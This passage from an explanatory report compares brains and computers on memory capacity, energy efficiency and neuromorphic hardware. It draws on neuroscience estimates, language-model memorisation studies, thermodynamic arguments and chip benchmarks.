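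Alemi also exceeded 2 bits per trained connection in a simulated network by adding a large layer of neurons with random, fixed inputs. But the simulations only required the network to hold a pattern it was already in. Recalling a pattern from an imperfect cue, which is what people usually need from memory, is harder. These results mean 0.11 bits is not an upper limit, but nobody has shown that a brain comes close to 4.7 bits.

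### What people can show they remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986), a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated the information in an adult's memory without considering synapses. He used how fast people take things into long-term memory and lose them, and how much information various tasks require people to remember. His estimates came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that is less than one bit per waking second.

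This seems very low because it counts only the information that behaviour reveals. Someone who can pick out a picture they saw earlier from 1,024 similar pictures must have kept at least ten bits about it. They may remember the picture vividly, but details that don't help them choose aren't counted.

The table compares the methods, using 10^14 synapses for the first three rows.

| What the method counts | Bits | Storage |
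|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable spine sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |
| Entropy of spine volumes and areas (Karbowski and Urban) | 1.9–3.4 × 10^14 | 24–43 terabytes |
| Patterns a model neuron can recognise, at most (Barrett and van Rossum) | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.4 terabytes |
| What people show they have learned (Landauer) | about 10^9 | 125 megabytes |

Interference between memories can account for the factor of about forty between the first row and the third. That leaves a factor of about ten thousand between the third row and Landauer's estimate. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant and that its many synapses need not all add to memory. Many synapses help people see, move and regulate their bodies. People also learn skills, such as riding a bicycle, that are hard to express as a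 number of correct answers.

So Landauer's figure is probably too low as an estimate of everything a brain has learned, and the anatomical figures are probably much too high. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have much more capacity than the facts require.

### Do machines store more?

Machines are clearly ahead in raw storage. Manufacturers sell 30-terabyte hard drives, so two of them would hold 59 terabytes, and a data centre has room for thousands. But a drive full of text doesn't understand questions or connect one fact with another. A fairer comparison is with an artificial neural network, which, like the brain, stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections.

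Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much such a network can hold. They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which had no pattern to discover, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole sequence 704. They then calculated how many more bits it would take to specify the sequence given the trained model's predictions. If it took 100, the model had memorised the other 604.

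As the researchers added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Most parameters are connection weights. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. So a weight, like a synapse, can have many more distinguishable states than the network can use as memory.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on what it has to memorise and how it is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier result of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits when small models memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model, and describes its estimates as lower bounds.

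At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise about 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the random-sequence experiments had about 20 million parameters. If it holds, the model's capacity is less than the 1.4 terabytes in the third row of the table, but thousands of times Landauer's estimate. A model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, almost thirty times his estimate. Language models very likely hold more facts than any person can state.

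Hinton's comparison of chatbots and brains implied that chatbots store about 100,000 times as much per connection. With these measurements, the ratio is only about 33 to one (3.6 bits against Barrett and van Rossum's 0.11). That ratio is also rough, because predicting a sequence and recognising a pattern are different tasks, and real neurons may do better than the model neuron. It still suggests that better storage explains only a small part of the apparent gap, and that most of it comes from what people and chatbots use their connections for.

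Computers have the advantage of exact copying, and a language model's weights can be copied this way, but the model doesn't hold an exact copy of the text it was trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise only about one two-thousandth of that text.

Computers are also faster at finding an item whose location they know. A memory chip can deliver data in roughly a ten-millionth of a second, whereas a single spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Measuring the strength of an individual synapse takes even longer. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse releases its chemical signal for only one spike in ten, about 1,300 spikes are needed to reduce the random variation to 8.3% by averaging. At one spike per second, that takes 22 minutes.

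Each neuron combines signals from thousands of noisy synapses at once, so a brain doesn't need 22 minutes to recognise a face. It also retrieves memories by their content, so a few notes can bring back a whole song. Computers can search by content too, but they need an index or have to compare the cue with a great many stored items. Computers' speed advantage is therefore clearer for looking things up than for recalling something from a vague cue.

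### What forgetting is good for

Exact memory isn't always an advantage for learning. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models at first memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better. One explanation is that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common.

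The effect depended on the amount of data relative to the model's capacity, so a smaller memory isn't better in itself. Engineers can get the same effect in a large model by training it on more text. They can also keep the original text on a drive, so the machine can both generalise and recall the text exactly.

Forgetting also makes room for new memories. Dubreuil and colleagues discuss a network whose two-state synapses can only become stronger. As memories accumulate, every synapse eventually becomes strong and the network can recall nothing. If synapses can also weaken, new memories gradually replace old ones and the network can go on learning, but it holds fewer memories at any one time. A network repeatedly shown noisy versions of the same patterns can learn the underlying patterns, but tolerating noise also reduces capacity. Dubreuil and colleagues compare the hippocampus to a network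 that learns from a single exposure, and the neocortex to one that learns slowly from repeated exposure.

An artificial network trained on one task and then on another may forget the first almost completely, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Knoblauch and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation that stored 25 blocks of memories one after another. In a network with fixed wiring, later blocks ruined the recall of earlier ones. A network that could replace unused synapses while keeping the important ones avoided the problem. It also learned better from four short sessions of rehearsal than from one long session of the same total length, as people do.

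The simulation shows that rewiring could protect old memories, but it remains to be shown how much of the brain's stability comes from rewiring. Computers, unlike brains, keep exact copies of old training data, so engineers can mix some of it into the new data to help a network learn new things without losing old ones.

### Are synapses the only store?

All the estimates based on synapses assume that synapses store long-term memories. Most neuroscientists think they are the main store, but how they preserve memories for decades is a puzzle. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. They favour the view that a memory depends on the pattern across a large population of spines, so losing one makes little difference.

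Some experiments suggest that memory does not depend only on the strength of synapses. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at MIT trained mice to fear a particular chamber and then gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice seemed to forget, and the synapses of the neurons that had been active during training had not strengthened as they usually would. Yet when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The memory may have survived in the pattern of connections between neurons. Synapses would then still store the memory, but spine size would be a poor measure of that storage.

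Other researchers look for memory inside the neuron. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University studied Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that can learn to pause their firing at a set delay after a signal. The cells learned the delay even when the researchers stimulated their input fibres directly, bypassing the circuit neuroscientists had expected to supply the timing. The group concluded that the cell itself stores the delay. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel goes further and argues that neurons store numbers in molecules, much as a computer stores them in memory.

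In a more contested experiment, David Glanzman's group at UCLA reported in 2018 that RNA from trained sea slugs made untrained slugs respond more strongly to touch. Critics say that the training only made the slugs more sensitive in general, and that RNA could trigger such a change without carrying a specific memory.

None of these experiments shows how many bits a neuron might store outside its synapses, so they don't give another estimate of the whole brain's capacity. But if the amount is large, the synaptic estimates are too low, and a copy built only from a brain's synapses would lack some of what the original brain had learned.

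## Does the brain use less energy than a computer for the same work?

A fair comparison of the energy used by brains and computers needs a common unit of work, and the answer changes with the unit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the chips that train a large language model together draw megawatts. Gebregiorgis and colleagues make the usual comparison, between one brain and thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at 300 to 700 watts each. Five thousand GPUs at 700 watts would draw as much power as 175,000 brains, but they may be training a model that millions of people will use, or answering thousands of questions at once.

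### Where the 20 watts go

An adult at rest uses roughly 100 watts. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or roughly 20 watts, nearly all of it from glucose. Cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. According to the medical review *Brain Temperature*, about 40% of the energy in the glucose goes into making ATP, and the rest becomes heat. The brain therefore gets about 8 watts of usable power from its 20 watts of fuel.

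Thinking hard barely changes how much energy the brain uses. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports on a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory that compared measurements of glucose use and blood flow during tasks and at rest. During a demanding task, the brain used only about 5% more energy, or one extra watt.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, calculated how much of the cortex's power goes to computation. In their account, a neuron computes when it combines its inputs into an estimate of something, and communicates when it passes the result on. The energy for computation is the ATP needed to pump out the ions that excitatory synapses let in between spikes. The energy for communication maintains the axon's resting voltage, produces the spikes and recycles the packets that hold chemical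 transmitters. By this count, the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. They also attribute 27% of the cortex's power to building synapses.

The exact split between computation and communication is uncertain and depends on how they are defined. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times that. Counting a spike as part of the computation would give a different ratio.

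Moving information takes a lot of energy in computers too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip needs about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. GPUs reduce the energy needed per calculation by using each number many times after fetching it.

### Operations per joule

Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. If so, a 20-watt brain achieves:

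10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule

Nvidia rates its B200, a GPU for data centres, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,000 watts. That is 2.25 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the brain is 22 times as efficient. In 4-bit arithmetic the chip is four times as fast, so the brain is less than six times as efficient. Four bits is a plausible precision for this comparison, since Bartol and colleagues estimated 4.7 bits for a synapse.

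These ratios are only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the B200 is 4.5 times as efficient as the brain in 16-bit arithmetic. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is more than 2,000 times as efficient as the B200.

The chip's rating is also a peak that real programs rarely reach, and it leaves out memory. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a single 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About a thousand GPUs could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at once. In the essay's comments, Cannell estimates that they would use around a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy. Each copy would therefore use 50 times as much power as a 20-watt brain, and running only one copy would still require powering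 most of the machine.

### Energy to learn

Twenty years of learning at 20 watts comes to:

20 watts × 175,320 hours ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

The adult figure is reasonable for a child, because a child's smaller body uses less energy but the brain takes a much larger share of it. Jamadar (2025) puts that share at up to half of the body's basal energy needs at its peak in early childhood.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 1,300 megawatt-hours, according to a widely used estimate by David Patterson and colleagues. That is about 370 times the energy a human brain uses while a person grows up. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, on chips rated at 700 watts. At that power, the chips would have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling, or more than 6,000 times as much as the brain.

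The brain clearly needs less energy per learner. However, the 3.5 megawatt-hours exclude the energy used over the course of evolution, which gave the newborn's brain its basic wiring and its ways of learning. Nobody knows how to assign a fair share of that energy to one child. The figures for models also exclude the failed experiments before the final training run, though that omission is surely much smaller.

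The comparison also changes when many people use the same model, because its copies need no further training. If copies of the largest Llama 3.1 model did work that would otherwise require more than about 6,200 trained people, the model would have used less energy on learning than those people did. Popular chatbots have far more than 6,200 users, but that doesn't show whether a model can replace a trained person.

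### Energy to finish a task

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how the company measured it. Prompts that require long reasoning use much more. Jegham and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a long prompt to the most demanding models could use about 30 watt-hours, but they inferred this from the models' speed and likely hardware.

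The table gives the time a person could work on the same energy.

| What counts as the person's energy use | Time on 0.24 watt-hours | Time on 30 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for a demanding task (1 watt) | 14 minutes | 30 hours |
| The whole brain (20 watts) | 43 seconds | 90 minutes |
| The whole body at rest (100 watts) | 9 seconds | 18 minutes |
| The body and an 80-watt computer (180 watts) | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |

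Suppose someone takes ten minutes to write a paragraph that a chatbot could produce from one median prompt. The writer's brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, 14 times as much as the chatbot. But it would have used 95% of that energy anyway, so writing the paragraph adds only 0.17 watt-hours, which is less than the chatbot uses. The first row is suited to estimating the energy a person saves by handing over a single task, and the lower rows to comparing the energy needed to run a machine with the energy needed to support a worker.

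This assumes that one prompt finishes the job. If the person has to spend five minutes checking the answer, that can easily use more energy than the chatbot did. An AI agent that works for hours may also call its model hundreds of times, so the energy used by a median prompt is little help in estimating the energy used by a long project.

### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum cost for one step in ordinary computing, the erasure of a bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM and not the psychologist who estimated human memory, identified it in 1961. Before erasure a bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible microscopic arrangements to fall, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by taking in heat. The least possible amount is:

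E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving uses Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. If every floating-point operation erases at least one bit, the bound is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This bound is very loose. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would be using nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum on each operation.

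Levy and Calvert find an even larger gap, of about 10^8, when they compare the information a neuron's computation yields with the energy it uses. Yet they also find that the neuron is well designed for a living cell, even though its parts remain far from the limit. In their model, the information gained per joule is highest when about 2,000 synaptic inputs get through to the neuron, close to the number they derive from data.

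### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell thinks Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard, because a switch using that little energy would be wrong about half the time or take forever to change state. He says a switch needs about 0.1 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules) for an error rate of 1%, and about 1 electronvolt, or about fifty times Landauer's minimum, to be highly reliable.

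He then estimates how much energy the brain's wiring needs. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to use this switching energy to pass on a bit. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 with less reliable signals and error correction. Real wires on chips use about as much. With roughly a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying an average of ten bits a second, the brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for wiring.

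Cannell assumes that each synapse performs something like an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision. He calculates that this needs about 100,000 charge carriers to overcome the noise, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain. He concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He thinks evolution kept the brain slow to save energy. The same design running at a billion cycles a second would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun.

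### The replies

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch has to hold more energy than Landauer's minimum, but it doesn't have to turn all of it into heat when the bit is erased. Multiplication can also be digital. Cannell's 8-bit multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is less than 0.32. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy because nothing is erased, so a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

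Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which discard the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should word this more carefully. Reversible computers would recover much of that energy, but they may never be practical at room temperature, and few people work on them.

That narrows the claim a good deal, but Cannell's model of wires faced an objection even for conventional electronics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced prizes for the best technical arguments, quotes the physicist Steven Byrnes's example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. When the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the whole wire's voltage rises with it. No segment copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's argument about erasure doesn't apply to them.

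Another prizewinner, spxtr, gave a commercially available coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre length carrying a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses 906 milliwatts as heat. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, it could carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. A thick cable can't replace the microscopic wires on a chip, and spxtr accepts that those wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules for engineering reasons. If so, better engineering might lower that figure.

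The contest's organiser was sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but ended up "much more skeptical". He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy were sensible. The critics have the stronger argument about fundamental physics, but Cannell's estimates still usefully describe how hard it is to beat the brain with hardware that people know how to build.

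### How far machines could pull ahead

If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, a machine of the brain's size and speed could be at most perhaps ten times as energy-efficient as the brain. He also thinks GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits, so chips would have little room to improve after they matched the brain. He takes this as evidence against a sudden leap far beyond human intelligence. If the critics are right, the room for improvement could be a factor of millions, but most of that improvement would require reversible or superconducting machines that nobody has built at close to the necessary scale.

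Machines could still become more intelligent than people even if they used more energy per thought. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* points out that birds fly very efficiently for each calorie, yet an aeroplane burning cheap fuel is much faster. A brain-sized network drawing one kilowatt would cost about $880 a year in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than a salary. Energy would matter more for very large numbers of machines. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that 5 terawatts, which they say is more than the world's supply, would run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. At one kilowatt each, 5 terawatts would run five billion.

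A better algorithm could also do the same work in fewer operations. A fast chip could recognise an image using a method that needs a thousand steps in sequence. Neurons are too slow for that, so evolution could not have used such a method even if it took far less computation overall. Cannell replies that these methods often use as much energy fetching data from distant memory as they save on computation, so he expects efficient machines to keep memory and processing together, as the brain does.

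## Do neuromorphic chips match the brain's efficiency?

Neuromorphic chips take several ideas from the brain, including keeping memory and processing together, as Cannell recommends. So far they don't match the brain's efficiency on the available measures. Some are far more efficient than GPUs on tasks that suit them, but the margin depends heavily on the task and on which GPU the developers chose for comparison.

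### Where the savings come from

A transistor that is nearly switched off still passes a small current, which grows exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a neuron's ion channels does. Carver Mead used this property to build circuits that behave like neurons without calculating any equations. According to *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (2025), "neuromorphic" originally meant only this approach, but the term has since broadened.

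Most chips now called neuromorphic put memory beside processing. Because fetching a weight from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than computing with it, designers split the memory into small blocks and give each block its own small processor, so the weights stay in place.

Storing weights in memory on the processor saves the most energy when each weight would otherwise be fetched for a single use. A GPU that serves 64 people at once (a batch size of 64) can fetch a weight once and use it 64 times, so there is much less energy to save. The network also has to fit in this on-chip memory, which takes up much more space per bit than a separate memory chip. A large network therefore has to be spread over many processors, which use energy to exchange data.

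Many neuromorphic chips also compute only when a spike arrives. If a camera is watching an empty corridor, hardly anything changes, so the chip does hardly any work. But each spike has to carry an address that identifies its source or destination. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, reporting whether each neuron fired takes 1,024 bits, one per neuron in a fixed order, while reporting only the active neurons takes a 10-bit address for each. Once more than 102 neurons fire, about 10% of the layer, the addresses take more bits than the full list. The chip also leaks some current while idle, so it uses power even when no spikes arrive.

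Analogue chips save energy by letting physics do the arithmetic. Some use memristors, devices whose electrical resistance can be set and then persists. Suppose a chip applies 0.2 volts to a memristor with a conductance of 3 microsiemens and 0.1 volts to another with a conductance of 5. By Ohm's law, currents of 0.6 and 0.5 microamps flow, and if the two devices share an output wire, the currents add:

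0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamps

A grid of memristors can compute thousands of weighted sums, the basic operation of a neural network, at once without moving any weights. But converters at the edge of the grid usually have to turn the results into digital form, and they can use up much of the energy saved, especially if the network needs high precision. The memristors' conductances also drift over time and differ between devices, which is the problem behind Hinton's mortal computation.

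### The main systems

The best-known systems combine these ideas in different ways.

| System | Developer | Design | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (2014) | IBM | Digital spiking neurons | 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip |
| NorthPole (2023) | IBM | Digital, with memory in every core and no spikes | 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory per chip |
| Loihi 2 (2021) | Intel | Digital spiking neurons whose spikes can carry a number | Up to 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses per chip |
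| Hala Point (2024) | Intel | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in one box | 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester | Small general-purpose processors that run neurons as software | 152 processors per chip, and about 5 million in the Dresden machine |
| BrainScaleS-1 | Heidelberg University | Analogue neurons that run about 10,000 times faster than biological ones | About 200,000 neurons per silicon wafer |

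IBM tested TrueNorth on detecting and classifying objects in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014) reports that the chip used 63 milliwatts, or about 2 thousandths of a joule per frame. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, gave a more general efficiency figure for the chip of 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. A synaptic operation is one spike's effect through one synapse.

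That makes a rough comparison with the brain possible. Assume 2 × 10^14 synapses, an average of one spike per second at each, and 20 watts:

2 × 10^14 ÷ 20 = 10^13 synaptic events per joule

TrueNorth performs 4.6 × 10^10 synaptic operations per joule, so the brain is about 220 times as efficient. Intel's announcement of Hala Point said the system performs up to about 380 trillion synaptic operations a second and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is about 1.5 × 10^11 operations per joule, so the brain is about 70 times as efficient as Hala Point.

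Both ratios could be off by a factor of about ten. The brain's advantage is five times larger if neurons fire five times a second. It is ten times smaller if we count only the spikes that make a synapse release its chemical signal, and only one in ten does. The brain also uses some of its 20 watts to keep cells alive, and a real synapse may do more than add a number to a total. On most of these assumptions, the brain is still much more efficient.

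Intel said Hala Point could do up to 20 quadrillion operations a second on ordinary deep networks, with an efficiency above 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Intel explained in a footnote that it had used an artificial network fed with random noise, in which about 10% of the neurons were active. The 20 quadrillion figure is over fifty times the 380 trillion synaptic operations a second that the hardware can do, so it seems to include operations that the system skipped because a weight or an input was zero. Skipping them does save energy, but a network with fewer zeros would gain much less.

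Intel's researchers had already found that a neuromorphic chip's advantage depends on the kind of network it runs. In a 2021 survey of results from the first Loihi chip, Mike Davies and colleagues reported "modest if any benefit" for conventional feedforward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output. Speed and energy efficiency improved greatly on certain problems where the network had feedback connections, used precise spike timing or had few active neurons.

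Neuromorphic hardware is well suited to simulating nervous tissue. Heidelberg University says that BrainScaleS-1 ran a widely used computational neuroscience benchmark with "order-of-magnitude" better efficiency than conventional methods. However, the researchers used a scaled-down version of the benchmark model, and the gain may not hold at full size, where the neurons have more connections.

### Faster than which GPU?

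NorthPole's measured advantage depends heavily on the chip it is compared with. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (2023) compares it with a GPU made by a similar 12-nanometre process. On ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as the GPU and responded 22 times faster. The Next Platform, a trade publication, identified the GPU as Nvidia's V100 and added a comparison with the newer H100, made by a 4-nanometre process. NorthPole processed only five times as many images per joule as the H100.

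Comparing NorthPole with chips made by a similar process isolates the benefit of its design, and a 4-nanometre version would presumably do better than the existing one. But a buyer who wants the most efficient machine needs to compare the existing NorthPole with the newest GPU.

Batch size makes a similar difference. Modha (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, reported that NorthPole ran a language model with 72.7 times the energy efficiency of a 4-nanometre GPU when both had to respond quickly. A GPU usually has to work in small batches to respond quickly, which wastes much of its capacity. Modha also reported 46.9 times lower latency, the delay before each piece of output, but against a different, 5-nanometre GPU in conditions that favoured energy efficiency. The two figures therefore can't be combined into a single comparison.

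NeuroBench, the benchmark suite described in *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems*, is meant to make such comparisons fairer. Anyone can enter a conventional or a neuromorphic system, and both kinds are tested on the same data with the same measure of accuracy. In one task, a network must learn 100 new spoken words in ten languages, from five examples of each, without forgetting the 100 it has already learned. Another task is to find objects in more than two hours of test video from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness.

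The suite tests complete systems and algorithms separately. Researchers measure a complete system's speed and energy use directly. They can test an algorithm on any computer, counting the memory it requires, the share of its neurons that are inactive and the number of synaptic operations it performs. Many of the strongest claims for spiking networks rest on such counts, but the suite's developers warn that the counts don't directly correspond to the energy a finished chip will use.

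### Cheap additions

In an ordinary network, a neuron's output can be any number, so the hardware multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to a running total. A spiking neuron's output is either 1 or 0, so the hardware adds the weight if there is a spike and does nothing otherwise. Addition takes less energy than multiplication, so researchers often estimate a spiking network's advantage by counting the multiplications it avoids.

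Making arithmetic more efficient saves little energy, because arithmetic uses only a small part of the total. *All in One Timestep* (Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Manon Dampfhoffer and colleagues of a spiking version of VGG16, an image-recognition network. Synaptic operations, which are additions, used only about 1% of the network's energy. Nearly all the rest went on moving weights and neurons' voltages to and from memory.

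Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, give costs that make the point easy to check. Their unit is the energy of one 32-bit addition. A multiplication costs 4 units and a memory access 5. An ordinary network needs a multiplication, an addition and four memory accesses for each connection, while a spiking network needs an addition and three accesses:

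ordinary: 4 + 1 + 4 × 5 = 25

spiking: 1 + 3 × 5 = 16

Counting arithmetic alone, the spiking network costs 1 unit instead of 5, a saving of 80%. With memory included, the saving is 36%.

A spiking network also usually has to repeat the work. In one time step, a neuron can only fire or stay silent. If it conveys a number by how often it fires, T steps let it express T + 1 values, so six steps give it seven values and matching a 4-bit number takes 15. At every step, each neuron that fires makes the hardware read its weights again. For two networks with the same connections, the spiking one uses less energy on them only if:

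16 × T × (share of neurons that fire at each step) < 25

With six steps, no more than 26% of the neurons can fire at each step. This limit is generous to the spiking network because it leaves out the energy for updating every neuron's voltage. Zhanglu Yan and colleagues compared spiking networks with ordinary ones that use low-precision numbers in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), and concluded that, with six steps, more than 93% of the neurons generally have to stay silent.

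Spiking networks can save energy, but mainly because they are sparse. Most neurons are silent, and the hardware skips the work their spikes would have caused. Castagnetti and colleagues try to improve on this by letting a spike carry a range of values instead of only 0 or 1. In their tests on small images, the network needed only one time step, and they estimate that it used a third of the energy of an equivalent ordinary network. The estimate includes memory accesses but wasn't measured on a chip. A network with one time step and multi-valued spikes is also a lot like an ordinary low-precision network that skips zeros, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from using spikes.

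Kranzlmüller and colleagues defend spiking networks with a different argument, that a fair test should compare networks of equal capability, measured by the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs. If both kinds of network reach their theoretical maximum number of regions, the spiking one uses less energy in many settings, especially when it is wide and sparse. But the maximum was a poor guide to the small, randomly initialised networks they tested, where the number of regions grew much faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones. They also assumed that the ordinary network never skips calculations involving zeros, although some hardware does.

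### A chip "matching speed of human brain"

In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao at Peking University published a paper on a memristor chip in *Science*. Two days later, a newspaper reported it under the headline *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026). The university went further in its own announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (Peking University, 2026). From these headlines, a reader could easily conclude that the team had built an artificial brain that thinks as fast as a person and runs faster than a leading AI processor.

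The chip reconstructs the shape of the brain's folded surface, which could help surgeons find their way during an operation. A small neural network calculates how points on a surface should move, and the chip moves them in repeated steps until the surface fits the folds. The work, as published, does not involve copying how a brain thinks or measuring how fast it thinks.

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a chip that uses precisely controlled conductance drift, normally a nuisance in memristors, in its calculations. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The chip was about 4 to 36 times faster than earlier specialised hardware for this kind of calculation and used about 12 to 25 times less power.

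The famous figure of 478 is the top of a range that starts at 50. The researchers obtained it by combining hardware measurements with simulations, and the GPU they used for comparison, the A100, dates from 2020. Specialised chips often outperform general-purpose ones at the tasks they were designed for, and this result gives no reason to expect a similar gain when running a language model.

### Language models on brain-like systems

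Language models are a harder test because they are large and need precise numbers. Some researchers have changed the models to suit neuromorphic hardware, and others have built hardware that can run ordinary models.

In 2023, Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues ran a language model on SpiNNaker 2, which they described as the first on any neuromorphic chip. It performed as well as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformers used in today's chatbots. They reported significant energy savings over conventional hardware when the model processed one input at a time. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter model to Loihi 2 by replacing its matrix multiplications with simpler operations. In preliminary tests, it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. That is a useful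 gain, but the model is tiny by current standards, and a data-centre GPU serving many users would be harder to beat.

The largest spiking models have run on GPUs. SpikingBrain, released by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in September 2025, comes in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The developers built the smaller one from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a non-spiking model from Alibaba, and say it kept about 90% of the original's performance after further training. On a text of four million tokens, it began responding over 100 times sooner than the original. That speed comes mostly from a way of relating distant words that takes less computation and doesn't require spikes. The developers also estimated a 97.7% energy saving over 16-bit multiplication, but they calculated this from the energy used in arithmetic, so the estimate has the weakness described above.

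Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, represent a number by when a neuron fires, so each neuron needs to fire at most once in a time window. They built spiking versions of BERT and GPT-2, two well-known older models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Earlier attempts lost a lot of accuracy. SpikeBERT, for example, averaged 65.1 on a set of English-comprehension tests where BERT scored 84.0. Zhao and colleagues report results comparable to the ordinary models on language understanding and common-sense reasoning. Their spiking models were still clearly worse on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, the task a chatbot performs. They acknowledge that their energy figures come from counting spikes.

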